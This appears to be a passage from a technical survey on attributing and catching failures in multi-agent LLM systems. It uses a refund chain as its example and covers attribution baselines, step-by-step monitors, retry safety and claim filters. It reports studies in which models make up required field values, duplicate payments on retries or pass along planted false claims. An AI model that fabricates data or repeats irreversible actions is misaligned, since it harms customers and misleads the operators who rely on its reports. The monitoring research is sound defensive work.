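Newer general models have brought the largest improvement with the least effort. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When's traces to several recent models with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

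Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models may hold more information than their answers show. When prompted, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a simple classifier that read the model's activations identified it in 47.6%. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures and compared with prompting, so some of its advantage could have come just from learning where in a run the labels usually fall.

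### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif show how much results can depend on where the labelled steps fall in a run. They tested a rule that always names the last step as the point where the failure began. On three sets of τ-bench runs by Llama agents, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Picking the step with the most unusual activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time, and GPT-4o also did worse than the rule on all three sets.

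The rule succeeds because most of these agents fail by giving up. In these runs, another agent could still take over and complete the task, so there is no decisive step. The labelling convention instead marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed a different set of 596 failed runs to find out how many had a decisive step. After each step, a program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. If they could before a step but not after it, that step counted as decisive. Only 66 runs (11%) had such a step. The share was 36% for the airline tasks and 2% for the shop tasks.

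They then tested rules based on position on 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random guess. (Both figures are high because many of the runs had only a few steps.)

The share of such failures was 7.6% in a coding benchmark and 87.4% in a set of telecom support tasks, so a shop has to measure its own. In the refund chain, a payment to the wrong customer has a decisive step, but there may be none when a refund agent gives up after one failed lookup. In that case, it is better to ask the model what was left undone than which step was wrong.

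This confusion about definitions caused some of the models' poor scores. On the longer airline runs, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently looking for a root cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral Small that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but the last-step rule was still more accurate on both.

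#### The correction

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that ignores the content:

1. Take the labelled runs and score three rules: always name the first step, the middle step or the last step.
2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat with many random halves and average the results.
3. Subtract this average from the method's accuracy. The difference is the method's lift.
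4. Test whether the lift could be chance, with a stricter threshold if several methods are under comparison.

On one set of airline runs, the activation method was right 53% of the time and the last-step rule was right 88% of the time, so the method's lift over the rule was −35 percentage points. The 53% would still look high next to Who&When's original scores.

A positive lift is evidence that a method used the content of the run. A method that uses the content carefully can still have a negative lift if the rule it is compared with fits the labels better.

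#### Which published gains survive

Position tells much less on Who&When, where the best simple rules are right 16% and 12% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif applied a version of the correction to ten published results there, and six passed:

| Method | Short runs | Passed? | Long runs | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 52% | Yes | 28% | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | 43% | Yes | – | – |
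| AgenTracer, not given it | 37% | Yes | – | – |
| AgenTracer, answer not specified | – | – | 21% | No |
| CORRECT | 38% | Yes | 17% | No |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29% | Yes |
| Who&When's own best | 25% | No | 9% | No |

RAFFLES has one model propose where the fault lies and another examine the first model's reasoning. AgenTracer is a model trained on planted and replayed failures. The best method tested on the original benchmark's long runs scored lower than always naming the last step as the start of the failure.

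The outcome also depends on which rules count as simple. Always naming the second step is right on 26% of the short runs, which is better than Who&When's best method. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above 26%. StepFinder, which Naagarajan and Streif didn't test, beats the rule by less than four points, or about five runs. The recent models in Zheng and colleagues' study weren't formally tested either, but their best results, 52% and 39%, are far above those of any of these rules.

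On τ-bench, none of the methods Naagarajan and Streif ran had a lift that remained after the correction. A team that labels a hundred of its own failures can do the same calculation in an afternoon, and should do so before paying for an attribution tool.

### Warning before the run ends

All these methods read the trace after the run has finished, when the money may already have gone to the wrong customer. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model that reads the trace as it grows. After each message, the model returns either "continue" or an alarm that names the suspected step and agent. In the failed refund, it could raise the alarm right after hop 2, before the database lookup and the payment.

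This is harder than explaining a known failure, because the model has to work without the later steps and without being told whether the run will fail. Training also requires successful runs that are sound at every step. A successful run may contain an error that a later agent repaired, and a model trained on it would learn not to flag that error. The researchers therefore discarded successful runs with invalid tool calls or messages that strayed from the current goal.

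The failed runs came from two sources. Some were made by planting an error in a successful run and letting the system continue; runs that still succeeded were discarded. Others had failed naturally, and several language models proposed and verified the decisive step. With the successful runs included, the dataset has about 2,300 examples from programming, mathematics and general agent tasks.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first, it saw pairs of unfinished traces that differed by one message. The right answer was "continue" for the shorter trace, which stopped just before the decisive error, and an alarm for the longer one, which included the error. The second stage rewarded the model for giving the right verdict, step and agent. When the researchers tried to train it in a single stage, it learned to call every trace safe.

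AgentForesight outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its F1 for exact alarms was up to 19.9% higher than the best of theirs, and its error in locating the step was about a third as large. The comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because it was trained for exactly this task and on failures generated in the same way as many of the test cases. Language models also labelled the natural failures, so the labels may contain those models' systematic errors.

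A monitor that gives a verdict after every message also has more chances to be wrong. If each message independently had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt about 8% of good refunds over eight hops (1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>). If 1% of refunds were bad, only about 12% of the interrupted refunds would be bad, even if the monitor caught every bad one. If it read the trace once, just before the payment, and was equally accurate, about half of the interrupted refunds would be bad.

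## What the system should do when a check fails

An alarm helps the customer only if a program or a person acts on it. If a monitor flags the wrong order number before the payment, the shop can log the alarm, return the message to the planner, hold the payment or stop the request. The wrong response can do more damage than the original fault, for example if a retry pays the same refund twice.

### Eight responses and their risks

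The table lists the usual responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Response | Faults it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the fault | Harmless anomalies, such as a slow but correct lookup | Nobody reads the log, and a real fault continues |
| Retry with the error | Malformed messages, temporary tool failures | It repeats an action or overloads a service |
| Repair the message | Faults with only one possible correction, such as a fence | It invents a missing value |
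| Ask an earlier agent again | Content that the agent had but didn't pass on | The agent repeats its mistake more confidently |
| Use a second source | Values that contradict an earlier message | The second source contains the same mistake |
| Hold the message | Doubts about a payment or another irreversible step | Good customers wait |
| Stop the chain | Loops, broken limits, a failing service | The customer gets nothing, and half-finished work remains |
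| Call a person | Conflicts that no record can settle | Reviewers who see mostly false alarms start approving everything |

### Retries that pay twice

A retry makes sense if the fault may go away by itself. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent system, notes that retries help with transient failures but waste time and budget on errors that will recur, such as a missing file. Many agent programs let the language model decide whether to retry. The three that *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares do this for failed tool calls, within a general limit of 25 to 40 steps. A shop should set a much lower limit for retrying payments.

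The hardest case is a timeout after hop 6. The refund agent has requested the payment but receives no answer, and it can't see what happened inside the refund service. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) presents Limbo, a simulated environment that tests agents on such cases:

| What happened to the request | Right response |
|---|---|
| The service never executed it | Check, then send it again |
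| The service executed it, but the reply got lost | Check, then do nothing more |
| The service will execute it 90 seconds later | Send it again with the same idempotency key, or wait and call a person |

Checking for the payment isn't always enough. If the agent finds no payment ten seconds after the timeout, the service may never have executed the request, or it may be about to. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore accepts only two justifications for a retry. Either the service guarantees that it ignores repeats with the same key, or there is proof that the first request has ended without effect and can't take effect later.

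Capable models still get this wrong. Liu and colleagues cite Limbo results for requests that the service executed late, where GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In their own test, they showed GPT-5.6 Luna an invalid key alongside the valid one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The program around the refund agent should therefore create the key once, store it and attach it to every attempt, so that the model never has to choose between keys.

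If a service doesn't support keys, checking before retrying still prevents many duplicates. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated two office tasks with frequent timeouts and other faults. An agent that retried blindly duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. For an agent that checked first and used keys, the rate was 20% on both. The prompt told the first agent not to check, so the test measures the effect of blind retries, not how often agents make them. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did slightly better than one that checked and then retried if necessary (80% success compared with 72%).

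### Retries that overload a service

If the chatbot runs a failed refund up to three times and the refund agent makes three attempts in each run, one refund can cause nine calls to the refund service. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five conventional services in which three failed 60% of the time. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With up to three retries at each service, only 41.5% succeeded, even though the delays between retries grew and were randomised, as is recommended. The retries increased peak load by only about a third, but they took up capacity that new requests needed.

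A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic and shrinks as failures rise. It brought the success rate back to 54.9%. A circuit breaker, which cuts off calls for 30 seconds once half of them fail, also kept the load near normal. In the refund chain, the simplest approach would be to let only one program retry any given failure.

A failed attempt may also make the next one worse if it stays in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt but only 81.2% within three, whereas independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. This is weak evidence that failed attempts harm later ones, because some tasks are harder than others, and agents that started afresh each time fell even further below the rate calculated for independent attempts. Still, giving the agent only its original input and the latest error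 has little downside.

### Repairs that invent the missing value

Suppose the order agent leaves out the report of damage, and the schema rejects the message because `report` is a required field. The easiest way for the agent to satisfy the schema is to write a report itself.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this with support tickets for calls with no transcript. GPT-5.5 never made up the customer's views when it answered in prose. When a JSON form required it to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it chose one in all 20 trials. In a free-text field on the same form, it wrote that no quote was available. It stopped inventing moods once the form allowed the answer "insufficient evidence".

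That remedy doesn't work for every model. In a related test, all nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials despite having the same option. The shop should allow a value such as `not_provided` in each required field that the customer may not have supplied, and test whether its model uses it. If `report` must be an exact quotation, code can also check that the words appear in the customer's message.

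### When intervening makes things worse

Even an accurate monitor can lower the success rate if the response to its alarms disrupts runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 to predict failures. When it predicted one, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, this lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from about 64% to about 38%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most four points.

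The change in the success rate is:

```
change = p × r − (1 − p) × d
```

Here *p* is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of good runs that it ruins. If 1% of refunds would fail and the intervention rescues half of them, it rescues 0.5% of all refunds. It does more harm than good if it ruins more than about 0.5% of the good refunds.

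Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention, before using it. That worked in a household simulation where the agent failed 89% of the time. But if the shop's agent fails on 1% of refunds, a sample of 50 would probably contain no failures, so the shop would have to add some deliberately.

The formula treats all failures as equally bad, which they aren't in a refund chain. It also favours holding a message over changing it, because holding a good refund delays it but leaves it intact.

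### Which checks should block

A payment to the wrong customer is hard to reverse, since the shop has to ask that customer to return the money. Comparing two order numbers in code takes milliseconds. The shop should therefore run this check between the refund agent and the refund service, where the agent can't skip it, and send the payment only if the check passes. If the checking program crashes, the shop should hold payments.

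A draft reply needs less protection. If the chatbot explains the returns policy badly, it can correct itself in its next message, so a language model can review the reply after it is sent, without making the customer wait. Before the chatbot sends a reply that confirms a payment, however, code should compare that reply with the refund service's response.

For the four faults in the refund example, reasonable responses would be:

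| Fault | First response | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence at hop 6 | Remove it in code, validate the contents and count the repair | Retry with the error found in the contents |
| Missing evidence at hop 5 | Tell the order agent which fields are missing and give it the customer's words | Ask the customer what happened |
| Paragraph on light bulbs at hop 5 | Discard it and repeat the original task to the order agent | Hand the request to a person after two attempts |
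| A1072 in place of A1027 | Hold the message and show the planner both numbers | Ask the customer which order is meant |

If the shop notices the wrong order number only at hop 6, it has to restart the chain from hop 2. If it corrected only the order number, it would refund 89 EUR for a lamp that cost 39 EUR.

While a payment is on hold, the chatbot should tell the customer that the refund is under review. The reviewer needs to see the conflicting messages side by side. Before releasing the payment, the program should check that nobody has already refunded the order by hand.

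### Protecting the action and the evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in a study of 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection sends lost messages again and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent and, if it isn't, reads it from the source again. The success rates were:

| Fault | No protection | Protection that helped | Success with it |
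|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Execution-side | 100% |
| Duplicate message | 0% | Execution-side | 100% |
| Valid message with content missing | 55.6% | Evidence | 100% |
| Evidence with a corrupted identity | 50.0% | Evidence | 100% |

Of 106 runs that failed without protection, execution-side protection rescued 72 and evidence protection rescued the other 34, with no overlap. A system therefore needs both, because resending an incomplete message doesn't complete it and checking the evidence doesn't stop a second payment.

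The perfect scores come from a few faults that the protections were designed to handle. On the Reddit tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when content had changed. The chain also succeeded 77.8% of the time without any fault, so the protection undid the damage from these faults but didn't fix the chain's other problems.

#### When every path carries the same fault

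Evidence protection works only if the chain can still get correct information from somewhere. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting the evidence on more and more paths, with 18 runs per condition. The table shows how many succeeded with both protections on:

| Where the fault struck | One path for the evidence | With a second path |
|---|---|---|
| First hand-over only | 18 | 18 |
| First hand-over and the evidence sent during recovery | 0 | 18 |
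| All paths | 0 | 0 |

When the fault affected every path, the check could still reject the evidence, but every replacement had the same fault. In the refund chain, looking up A1072 again would fail in the same way, and only the customer's original message would help.

The second path also hid errors. In a related test without evidence protection, all the runs with two paths succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The success rate alone would not have shown these errors, which evidence protection removed.

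Reading the source again only after a failed check, rather than in every run, also saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15% of the total.

### A filter that tracks individual claims

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks the claims within each message and records where they came from. It works like this:

1. A program intercepts the message, and a language model splits it into single claims, such as "the customer's order is A1072".
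2. A small model compares each claim with those already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass, and claims that contradict them fail. All others count as uncertain.
3. The treatment of uncertain claims depends on the mode. The fast mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies them all against a knowledge base.
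4. If any claim fails, the filter holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of attempts, it removes the claims that still fail and sends the rest.
5. A graph records each claim, its source and the claims it supports or contradicts, so engineers can later trace a false claim back to the agent that introduced it.

The filter would catch A1072 at hop 2 if it had already confirmed A1027 from the customer's message. Otherwise it would treat A1072 as uncertain, and the fast mode would forward it.

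Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three agent frameworks and measured how often the final result was free of them:

| Mode | Free of the claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In a separate test, unprotected runs used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. A rough comparison suggests that the filter uses three to eight times as many tokens and takes four to five times as long. At that rate, a nine-second refund would take more than half a minute.

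The averages include the plainly worded claim, which rarely succeeded anyway. For the two persuasive wordings (company policy and a security warning), the average was 86% in fast mode and 93% in strict mode. The weakest single result was 58.3%, in fast mode on the LangGraph framework.

Detection without blocking barely helped. Only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any filter, and these runs used nearly five times as many tokens. Blocking without a way to continue was little better. A rival method that replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder kept 79% of results free of the claim, but only 11% were also usable.

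A full claim filter is probably excessive for refunds. The shop can get much of the benefit by comparing the critical values it already extracts from each message.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

A shop can't afford to have a language model check everything, so it makes sense to use the cheapest checks most widely. With 1,000 refunds a day, the work might divide like this:

| Check | What it reads | Daily volume | Can it hold a payment? |
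|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in code | Every message | 8,000 messages | Yes |
| Small statistical detector | Every run | 1,000 runs | No, it raises too many false alarms |
| Language model | Flagged runs and a random sample | About 120 flagged runs, plus 20 others | Only for a payment that a rule has already questioned |
| Person | Whatever the model can't dismiss | About 50 runs | Yes |

The volumes are based on the assumptions that 1% of refunds fail, the detector performs as LumiMAS did on hallucinations, and the language model dismisses 60% of the false alarms. The random sample is included because the detector would give the payment for A1072 a low score.

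Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with a similar structure. Light statistical and machine-learning detectors first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer analyses those sessions and returns a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. The service reads OpenTelemetry logs and traces in the background, so it adds no delay for the customer but can't hold a payment while the analysis runs.

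Operators have to request access to the service and record the full text of prompts and responses. It covers only agents that are built with Google's Python kit, run on Google's platform and have their logs stored in the United States. It mainly looks for security problems, such as misuse of tools, but also for endless loops and faults that spread between agents.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises operators who assemble their own monitoring to record message rates, response times, errors for each pair of agents and changes in which agents communicate with each other, then set alarms for departures from the normal pattern. Falling scores from automatic evaluations serve as an earlier warning. The guidance also recommends scheduled log searches for loops and instructions from unexpected senders, and a runbook explaining how to investigate an alert, whom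 to call and how to fix the problem.

Neither company's documentation gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many bad refunds either approach would catch. The shop can find out by planting a few dozen wrong order numbers in a test copy of its chain, then counting the alerts and measuring how long after the payment they arrive.
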